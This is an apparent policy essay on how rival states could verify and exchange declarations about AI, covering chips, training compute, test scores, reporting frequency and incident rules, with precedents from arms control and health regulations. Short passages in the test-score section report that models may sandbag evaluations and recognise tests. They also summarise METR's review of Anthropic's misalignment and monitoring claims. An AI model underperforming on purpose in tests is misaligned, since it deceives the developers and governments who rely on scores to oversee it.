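When a government gives notice of a missile test, a rival's sensors can confirm that the missile flew on the stated day. If a government announces that one of its companies has tested a new model and found it safe, the rival has no comparable way to check. Such a notice is easy to give, but it may not do much to reassure a suspicious rival.

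AI is also more visible than the word "software" suggests, because the data centres where developers train it can be observed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological arms and rates it "unobservable", but that rating is fair only for a file of weights.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) bases an argument on this difference. It accepts that AI in general is in the dead zone, but makes an exception for a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. The economy and the armed forces could not yet depend on superintelligence, because it would not exist. States could reduce the risk of exposing secrets by keeping the computers that run military AI away from those that train new models. The paper concedes that this would get harder if developers could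 spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

A huge data centre is good evidence that someone is training or running large models, but its size doesn't show who will use them. Outsiders therefore have a reasonable chance of detecting a very large project but a poor chance of learning what it is for.

Private ownership affects the trade-off too. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where civilian firms own the sites and play no role in national security. AI companies own many of the sites, but some companies now also work for defence ministries. Separate data centres for government work would help, for the same reason that *The Manhattan Trap* argues for keeping training and military use apart. Companies would probably resist if this left expensive chips idle.

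### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Coe and Vaynman list improved sensors among the things that make agreements easier, because a state that can see enough from outside doesn't need to send inspectors. Daley argues that with AI, better tools can also make agreements harder.

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size, and let a joint body check for undeclared ones. Daley's argument then runs roughly as follows:

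1. The joint body asks for records of how many chips each site has, how they are connected and how busy they are.
2. Each government realises that the other could feed these records into AI tools, along with satellite images, power use and hiring data. The tools might work out a company's development schedule, or how quickly the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. Stored records may reveal even more to the tools of the future.
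3. Each government assumes the worst and hands over less.
4. With less data, both are less sure that the other has declared everything. Opponents of the agreement at home use this doubt to demand stricter checks.
5. Stricter checks need more access, which makes the fear of spying worse, and the cycle starts again.

The fourth step has a precedent in the talks on banning nuclear tests. An explosion in a large enough underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal, so a cheat might hide a test this way, but nobody knew how practical that was. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions that most favoured a cheat and said that any remaining risk was too much. In early 1963, Moscow was offering three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley says that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed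 that year left out underground tests, the only ones that needed inspections.

Daley's argument doesn't really contradict Coe and Vaynman's. In the invented example above, a deal was possible if monitoring had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of catching a cheat. Better tools help by letting the monitor reach one in three with less access. But they also let it learn more from whatever access it gets, so the inspected state may feel unsafe well before the chance reaches one in two. Spy satellites mostly had the first effect, since a photograph of a silo reveals few other secrets. The second effect could be larger for a busy data centre, because its records contain many. Daley shows that this could happen, but nobody has yet run such a scheme for AI, so there is no evidence of how strong the effect would be. His main remedy is to design monitoring that reveals the fact being checked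 and very little else.

A simple notice avoids part of this cycle because it involves no inspectors and no standard of proof to argue over, but it doesn't avoid the second step. After a few years of notices about large training runs, a rival would have a useful record of how often each company trains a new model and how quickly that pace is increasing.

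## What can states count when the thing that matters is a capability?

Every year, each state participating in the Vienna Document tells the others how many tanks it has. The number is a useful guide to strength, even though it doesn't show how well the crews are trained or whether they have enough fuel. Officers in every army know roughly what a tank can do, and a second hundred tanks add about as much as the first. A state that wants more has to build or buy them and store them.

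Rival states worry about what each other's AI models can do, such as break into a power grid, but nobody can count a capability directly. A declaration about AI would have to count something else as a stand-in. The table compares tanks with four possible stand-ins.

| What states could count | What it measures | Who can observe it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | Armour an army could field | Satellites, inspectors, spies | Leaves out training, fuel and repair |
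| Chips and data centres | Capacity to train and run models | The owner exactly; satellites roughly | Doesn't show who uses the chips, or for what |
| Training compute | Effort put into one model | The developer | The same effort produces a better model each year |
| Number of models | Distinct systems | Anyone, for released models; otherwise the developer | One model can run as ten copies or a million |
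| Test scores | Performance on chosen tasks | Anyone with access to the model | Scores reach a maximum, vary with the set-up, and can be low on purpose |

### Chips and data centres

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the usual method, dividing a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 910C comes to about 0.76 and Nvidia's newer B200 to about 2.5, so by this measure a million 910Cs equal about 300,000 B200s. Peak speed is an incomplete measure, because a large training run also depends on memory and on the links between chips.

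Outsiders can estimate this capacity without anyone's permission. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, did so for a campus in Inner Mongolia. They work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, and their method went roughly like this:

1. They bought satellite images and looked for cooling equipment, because AI servers give off far more heat than ordinary ones. One part of the campus had similar buildings but few cooling towers, so they left it out.
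2. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they estimated that the computers in the other four finished buildings could draw 286 megawatts.
3. They checked whether the buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fans had left coloured ghosts, a sign that the blades were turning. They concluded that three of the four buildings were in use.
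4. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, and assumed four months between sale and installation, to work out what was inside. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips.

The total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also dates each stage of construction, starting with land clearance in October 2023, and projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

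That is a lot to learn without an inspector, but satellites can't see inside a building, and the last step relies on sales estimates and Huawei's own statements about its chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 76% of the racks are full, a figure reported for the whole district. Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, so if Huawei declared 50,000 when it had 100,000, their method could not show that the declaration was false.

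Images of Chinese sites also miss the computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that researchers have a reasonable idea of how many physical chips China has, but not of how much computing it rents, because cloud providers don't share that information. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, estimates China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that is even roughly right, China rents about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. A declaration that covered only chips on a country's own soil would count all of this computing as other countries'.

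Governments and industry bodies already publish national totals of computing power. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a figure, released at a Chinese conference, of 788 exaFLOPS (788 billion billion operations a second) in June 2025. That is about what 800,000 H100 chips can do at the same numerical precision. Such a total is easy to announce, but nobody abroad can check it without a list of sites.

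### Training compute

A developer could instead declare how many operations it used to train each model, a figure that only the developer knows exactly. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

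The number 10^26 matters because a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, and California's 2025 AI safety law both used it to identify the most advanced models. Kaplan attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress, meaning training methods that get more out of the same amount of computing.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this progress is. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, then related each model's capability to its training compute:

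C = k × ln(F) + b

A model's capability, C, can be written as C = k ln(F) + b, where F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much capability rises with each unit of ln(F), and b is the quality of the developer's methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing larger and smaller models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because methods hardly varied within a generation. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. After a year, a developer can therefore reach the same C with ln(F) lower by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, which means about one-sixth as many operations.

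So each year a developer could reach the same capability with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before. The table below applies this to a model that takes 10^26 operations today. The last column assumes each H100 runs at about 40% of its peak speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| When | Operations needed | H100s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
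| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 |

At first, the run would take up a large part of a site like Horinger for three months. Two years later, it would fit in one hall of an ordinary data centre, where a satellite would be unlikely to detect it. A government that had promised to declare every run above 10^26 operations could leave this one undeclared without breaking its promise.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. At 50, the same model would need 4 × 10^22 operations after two years. The three LLaMA generations gave yearly gains of about 5, 4 and 20 times, and the researchers could not explain why the last was so high. Negotiators could write a threshold that falls every year, but they would have to guess how fast to lower it.

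Anthropic's disclosure started an argument about whether monitoring compute still makes sense. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" of the 2026 models need not include the strongest ones. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and if newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival would still need about 10^26 to match it. Nesov's figures are guesses, but he is right that what matters is the compute needed for dangerous abilities, which may be well above what a typical release needs. At sixfold a year, however, this delays the problem by only about a year.

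Companies have also discussed a measure that takes better methods into account. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But later stages can add a lot of ability without changing this number. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives examples from Kaplan's article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so American and Chinese figures would not be comparable unless both sides agreed on a text.

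Daley considers training compute useful only as a warning sign and expects any scheme will have to change what it monitors as the technology changes. A scheme would also need rules for adding up the compute used in a training run that a developer had split between several companies or countries.

### Number of models

Counting models is probably the worst of the four, although it sounds closest to counting tanks, because an outsider can count only the models that companies have announced. When Kaplan published his charts, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, drew attention to three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, the strongest that Anthropic had released, so a count of Anthropic's public models before that day would have left out its best one.

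A complete list of models would not help much either, because it would not limit how many copies could run at once. Suppose country A has one model and 800,000 chips, country B has ten models and 8,000 chips, and every eight chips can run 40 copies of a model at a time, each working on a different task. Country A could then run 4 million copies, a hundred times as many as country B's 40,000, even though B has ten times as many models.

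The real gap between the United States and China has been similar, though less extreme. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, while the United States kept far more chips, and better ones.

Inference capacity, the computing power available for running models, would be better to declare because it limits the number of copies that can run. A country with spare chips can run more copies or get better work from each. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how an AI agent's results improve as its user spends more on running it, and compares this with what the same money buys in human labour.

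The limit can change, though. If engineers found a way to run 80 copies on eight chips that now run 40, both countries could run twice as many copies without buying anything. A company can also move many of its chips from running models to training them, so a figure for inference capacity may describe only how the company is using its chips this month.

One answer is to declare how the chips are used. Anthropic did this voluntarily in September 2026, when it published the allocation of its compute as one of three measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want every leading company to log each job, with its chip-hours and purpose, and to publish the totals. In one of their examples, research to make models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute. In another, where the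 company has agreed to slow down, it takes 20%. They admit that the basic version would be unreliable if a company tried to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. The auditors would need to see much of the company's business, which is easier to imagine within one country than between rival states.

### Test scores

Tests come closest to measuring what rivals want to know. If a model can find and exploit flaws in well-defended software during a test, it can presumably do so elsewhere. Anyone can test an open-weight model, so the United States doesn't have to take China's word for what a Chinese one can do. If a company has not released a model, other governments have to rely on what they learn from the company and anyone it allows to test the model.

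The trouble starts when models get good at the test. Ho and colleagues describe a score as an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here D is the difficulty of the test and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With an invented α of 2, a model two units above the difficulty scores 98.2%, and one three units above scores 99.8%. Frontier models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, so almost two years of progress would raise the score from 98.2% by only about 1.5 percentage points.

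AI systems quickly approach the limits of what tests can measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce published research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. METR, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

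Combining many tests into one scale, as Ho and colleagues do, makes saturation less of a problem. In simulations, their method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But when they simulated progress at a steady pace, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. That is sensible for researchers, but the method would be a poor basis for a message between governments, which might panic at a false alarm.

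The wording of the questions, the software tools around the model and the computing power it may use on each answer can also change scores a lot, so two honest testers could report different results for the same model. A shared scale doesn't solve this. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that, unlike a thermometer, no measure of AI has units of constant size. States therefore can't treat a model that scores 80 as twice as capable as one that scores 40, the way they can count 200 tanks as twice as many as 100.

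A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, if it recognises a test and has some reason to hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats sandbagging as a possible route to catastrophic harm, and lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The model's owner can lower its scores more simply by giving it poor tools or too little time. A government would have a reason to allow this if it wanted to hide a lead, and to inflate the scores if it wanted to deter a rival.

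### What METR found in Anthropic's report

The same risk report shows how much an outsider can assess from a developer's own account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims their developer didn't intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or censor the review and did neither.

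The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

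In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered AI that automates AI research. Anthropic provided extensive private data for the review. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but it thought the July models might plausibly have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as its own early warning.

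The two reviews dealt with different risks, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra access mattered. The reviewers could accept a company's conclusion while doubting some of its reasoning, partly because they had seen private material. A Chinese ministry would normally have only the public version and would be less inclined than METR to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. If the risk was low mainly because the models were limited, the October finding might not hold for the next model.

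### Chips and power still set a ceiling

Counting hardware remains useful. Better methods change what a given number of chips can do, but nobody can train or run a large model without chips. Kaplan, whose figures did the most to weaken the case for compute thresholds, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

A secret stockpile large enough to overturn the balance would also be difficult to build. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia. One bottleneck is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. These figures compare companies, not countries, since Nvidia sells worldwide and China also uses Nvidia chips,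 but they suggest that large surprises are unlikely.

How much the ceiling reassures states depends on what they fear. If Washington and Beijing want to know who could run more AI agents in a crisis, the ratio of their chips is informative, even as methods improve, provided both sides learn the improvements. The ratio matters much less if they worry about one particular ability, such as getting through a power grid's defences. If training methods become six times more efficient each year, a country with a twenty-fifth of its rival's compute could train a model as good as the rival's current best within about 22 months, provided it had the same methods. The rival would probably have a better model by then, but both models would endanger the power grid.

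A useful declaration would list large data centres with their power capacity and number of chips, give the rough split of computing capacity between training and running models, and include capacity rented abroad. States could use satellites to roughly check the power figures, but would have to take the rest largely on trust.

China may not want to provide all of this. A list of chips by type would confirm how far behind it is, and might reveal Nvidia chips it had obtained despite American export controls. Britain opposed inspections between the world wars for a similar reason. The power capacity of large sites would be the easiest part to start with, because neither government would reveal much beyond what can already be estimated from satellite images.

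## How long does a declaration about AI stay true?

A government's list of models and test scores could be accurate on the day it is sent and badly out of date six months later. States that exchange military information have mostly done so once a year. That has been often enough for information about armies, but whether it is often enough for AI depends on what states declare.

### Two yearly exchanges

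Under the Vienna Document, each of the OSCE's 57 states tells the others by 15 December how its armed forces will be organised on 1 January, how many people will serve in them and what major weapons they will have. The 1992 version, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, set the same deadline. States also exchange defence plans and budgets. Under an OSCE (2022) decision, they are to send the return over the organisation's own network, with a scanned letter certifying that it is authentic.

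Most OSCE states file their returns. The OSCE's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) says the exchange "remained at a high rate", though some states sent nothing and others withheld their data from certain recipients. The returns aren't public, so outsiders can't count them exactly. But the US State Department (2025) names four states that sent no data for 2024: Russia (whose latest figures were for January 2022), Armenia (2020), Kyrgyzstan (2014) and Uzbekistan (2003). *The OSCE as a Yardstick for Multilateral Security* (Douglas, 2025) says Ukraine also stopped reporting after the Russian invasion, so at most 52 of the 57 states can have filed in full. Gaps were common before the war too. In a leaked American cable from December 2008, published by the news site Scoop, diplomats counted paper returns from 44 states.

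The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Instead, its 189 parties (as of December 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) have agreed to fill in forms every year on high-security laboratories, biodefence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories, relevant laws and past weapons programmes. The forms are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year.

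Only about half of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have filed confidence-building returns in a typical recent year. Shearer, Potter and colleagues also found, in *BWC Confidence Building Measures*, little analysis of the returns and doubts about whether they were complete and accurate. The public can read a return only if the state that sent it agrees. A working group set up in 2022 to strengthen the convention was still examining transparency measures in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

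The age of the figures was the smallest problem with these systems. If an army adds 5% to its tanks each year, a year-old return is wrong by about 5%. Troops can move much faster than that, but the Vienna Document covers movements separately, through notices and inspections. High-security laboratories take years to plan and build, so a year-old list of them should still be mostly right. Russia's biological returns have a more serious problem, which is that they leave things out, and more frequent reporting would not fix that. According to the State Department, Russia consistently reports "nothing new to declare" about biodefence research and has never mentioned its defence ministry's sites, one of which it was renovating at a cost of millions of dollars.

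### A simple model of staleness

Suppose the capability of a country's best AI doubles every d months. A declaration that is a months old then understates it by a factor of:

2^(a/d)

If d is 4, the declaration is too low by a factor of two after four months and a factor of eight after a year. The average over the year is:

d ÷ (12 × ln 2) × (2^(12/d) − 1)

With d = 4, this is about 3.4. For the army growing by 5% a year, d is about 14 years and the average error is under 3%.

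The best-known measurement of d comes from METR. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's figures for the leading models, whose time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling every 89 days since 2024. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task lengths from how well models do on the tasks, and finds a doubling about every six months.

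| Doubling time | Error in a year-old declaration | Average error over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 3.1 times |
| 89 days | 17 times | 5.7 times |

Following the Biological Weapons Convention's calendar would make this worse. A return describing AI at the end of December would be three and a half months old when it arrived in April, and more than fifteen months old when the next one replaced it. At 131 days per doubling, it would by then be off by a factor of twelve.

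The receiving government could correct for some of this. If a rival declared a time horizon of 10 hours a year ago, its analysts could multiply by the usual growth. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 131-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, so they would estimate between 48 and 106 hours today. That range is wide, but much better than assuming the horizon is still 10 hours. However, this works only if the rival has progressed at the usual rate, and the government fears that it hasn't.

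### What the doubling time leaves out

The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons behind it. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This helps the staleness model, which needs only the doubling time.

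A declared time horizon can become outdated because the test changes. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although none of these models had changed. If governments had already exchanged such figures, they would have had to explain to each other why the old ones were wrong.

The newest models are also the hardest to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate of a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) follows METR's practice of excluding models with horizons above 16 hours from the trend, so a fitted doubling time may not reflect the latest progress at all. METR added much longer tasks in November in an update by Kinniment, Shetty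 and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure".

That update also included work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a single doubling time describes some abilities much better than others. A ministry worried about its power grid would want to know how fast hacking ability grows, which may differ from the general trend.

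The horizon measures only how long tasks take people, and a short task can do more harm than a long one, so a horizon eight times as long does not make a model eight times as dangerous. The factors in the table are best read as a warning about how soon a declaration needs replacing.

### Progress comes in steps

The formula describes a smooth curve, but companies release models one at a time. A declaration of a country's best model stays correct until a better one exists, and may then be badly wrong. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's time horizon estimate rose from about 5 hours to about 12. In the autumn of 2026, Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis.

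Scores on a single test can change even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. A yearly return sent in March would still have listed a score below 1% until the following March.

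Companies' public models lag behind their internal ones. Anthropic's unreleased November model, for instance, was well ahead of anything the company sold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers only released models, and METR sometimes measures them late or skips them. If a company's public models trail its internal ones by three months, a declaration based on the public ones is already too low by a factor of about 1.6 when it is sent.

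### What ages slowly

Much of what governments might tell each other about AI changes far less quickly than this. The lifetimes below are rough estimates.

| Declared item | What makes it out of date | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| List of models | The next release | Weeks |
| Abilities of the best model | A new model, better tools, extra training | Weeks to months |
| Split of chips between training and running models | A company's decision | Weeks to months |
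| Number of chips at each site | Deliveries | Months |
| Sites and their power capacity | Construction | A year or more |
| Offices to contact | Staff changes and reorganisations | Often years, but can end overnight |
| Rules and doctrine for military use | A new government, or a war | Years |

Another OSCE exchange, a yearly questionnaire about how states control their armed forces, provides some evidence for the last row. Douglas compared the answers over time and found that they changed slowly. Germany's answers mostly explained its constitution until 2018, when they became more political, and they changed again after the invasion of Ukraine. She also calls what Russia and Belarus wrote about democratic control "detached from reality". Doctrine stays current longer than a test score, but states can misdescribe it more easily.

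Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the main problems of military AI may stay the same as the technology develops, though new uses raise doubts about whether existing rules are enough. For example, a rule that an officer must approve every strike could remain workable through many changes of model, but a rule that the officer must first read each recommendation might become impractical if a system produces thousands an hour.

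The form can go out of date as well as the answers. According to the German Federal Foreign Office, the OSCE states normally revise the Vienna Document every five years, but Russia has blocked this since 2016 and rejected a package that Germany and 33 other states proposed in 2019. A form for AI that asked about training runs above a fixed size would need changing much sooner, because training methods improve quickly. Washington and Beijing would do better to let technical staff revise the form without reopening the agreement.

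### More returns, updates or plans

The obvious remedy is to report more often. If the declared quantity doubles every 131 days, the largest error falls from a factor of 6.9 with yearly returns to 2.6 with half-yearly ones, 1.6 with quarterly ones and 1.2 with monthly ones. Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra returns.

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is a precedent for frequent reporting. A US official quoted by the Federation of American Scientists told the Senate in 2018 that the treaty's twice-yearly data, its notifications and its 18 inspections a year showed how many weapons Russia had and where they were. But this frequent reporting was no more resistant to a political breakdown than yearly reporting. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, and then stopped providing the data and notifications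 (US State Department, 2025).

Each return also takes work. Douglas, who interviewed military advisers and OSCE staff, describes deadlines throughout the year that burden small states most. The United States and China have plenty of officials, but they would have to collect the figures from companies, check them and remove secrets. If that took two months, even a monthly return would be at least two months old when it arrived, and its figures would be too low by a factor of about 1.4. Software could shorten the process. The OSCE has used a digital reporting tool since 2024, and Douglas was told that it exposes mistakes sooner and has therefore made states more careful about what they send.

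More frequent reporting also reveals more to rivals, though how much more depends on the item. Repeating a data centre's location each quarter tells them nothing new, but regular test scores would show how quickly a company was improving, and perhaps which changes to its methods had worked.

The first disclosure of a site can be the most sensitive. In a June 2025 statement to the OSCE, *Implementation of OSCE politico-military commitments*, Russia's delegate Vladimir Kravchenko said Russia was withholding military data partly because other states were not sending it theirs. He also said Russia's opponents had passed information about its sites to a "third party" that used it for attacks. The argument is self-serving, given that Russia had invaded its neighbour, but a state that feared sabotage of its data centres might well reason the same way.

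States could deliberately declare their test results late, for example by six months, so that others would see the trend without learning exactly what the newest models could do. This might make capability data easier to share, but it wouldn't help a government that feared a rival's sudden lead.

Another option is for states to update their declarations when a relevant event occurs. This takes little work when nothing is happening and provides information when it matters. But when a state sends no update, others cannot tell whether nothing has happened or the state has decided not to report a change. Adding a yearly declaration helps, because a government then has to put "no change" in writing and can later be caught in a lie. The OSCE uses a similar mixture for cyber security, where states exchange information every year but report a change of contact within thirty days.

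Declaring plans in advance works well for things that take a long time to build. A government could declare the data centres it expects to open over the next two years, and satellite images would show whether construction matched. Plans for capability are much less dependable, because a company can say what it will spend on a model but not how good the model will be. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By 5 March she thought that forecast was much too low. A ministry is unlikely to forecast better, and its rival could not be sure whether a low forecast was a mistake or deliberately misleading.

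Governments could exchange information once a year on sites, power capacity, construction plans, responsible offices and rules for military use, and report changes of contact within days. Chip numbers would be worth updating twice a year. Governments would do better to report capability when a model passes an agreed level than on a fixed schedule.

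## Which AI events should one government report to another?

A rule for reporting events has six parts: the trigger (what kind of event), the threshold (how big or serious), the deadline, the content of the notice, the recipient, and who decides that the trigger has been met. In the 1988 missile agreement, the trigger is a launch, the threshold is that the missile is intercontinental or submarine-launched, and the deadline is 24 hours beforehand. The notice gives the date, the launch area and the impact area, and goes to a centre in the other capital. Who decides that the trigger has been met hardly matters in this case, because a government knows when it is about to launch a missile.

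The sixth part matters most for AI. If two governments promise to report "serious AI incidents", someone has to decide which incidents are serious, often before anyone knows what happened. Governments have faced the same difficulty with nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks.

### Nuclear accidents

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing for two days. By then a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

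The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers accidents that release radioactive material, or are likely to, if the material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety. The convention sets no numerical threshold, so the country that had the accident must judge whether it meets these conditions. If it does, the country must notify the states at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), giving the time, place and nature of the accident. Details of the cause, the weather and radiation readings can follow.

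The convention also covers accidents at sites run by companies under a state's jurisdiction, so private ownership of a reactor doesn't excuse a government from reporting. That makes it a closer precedent for AI than anything in the Vienna Document.

In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency added a severity scale, INES. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times worse than the last. Raters consider harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and the loss of safety layers even if nothing escaped, so they can rate a near miss. The IAEA asks countries to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours.

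An accident's first rating can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 a month after the accident. A rule that made governments wait for a reliable rating would have delayed the report by a month, too long for it to be useful.

### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which nearly every country has accepted, handle uncertainty with four questions about an outbreak:

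- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

The government should assess urgent reports within 48 hours. If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, it must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. A single case of any of four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, requires notification regardless of the answers. A government that isn't sure can consult the WHO without formally notifying it.

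The government decides whether to report an outbreak, but the WHO can also pick up unofficial reports and ask the government about them. The government should send a first reply within 24 hours. In the case of Covid-19, the WHO noticed a public statement from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, asked China about it the next day and got an answer on 3 January. The reply was late, but the WHO could ask without waiting for China to report the outbreak.

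The regulations have been less successful at protecting countries that report promptly. South Africa announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from the region. An AI company that reports an accident similarly risks lawsuits and lost customers, and its government risks handing a rival a propaganda victory.

### What AI companies already have to report

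A government can only report what it knows, and most of what it knows about AI events comes from companies. The table lists the main reporting duties in the European Union, California and New York. The EU incident deadlines come from the 2025 code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute reaches 10^25 operations, or the company learns that it will | 2 weeks | European Commission |
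| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including loss of weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
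| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| California SB 53 | The same, with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours from determining that one occurred | State authorities |

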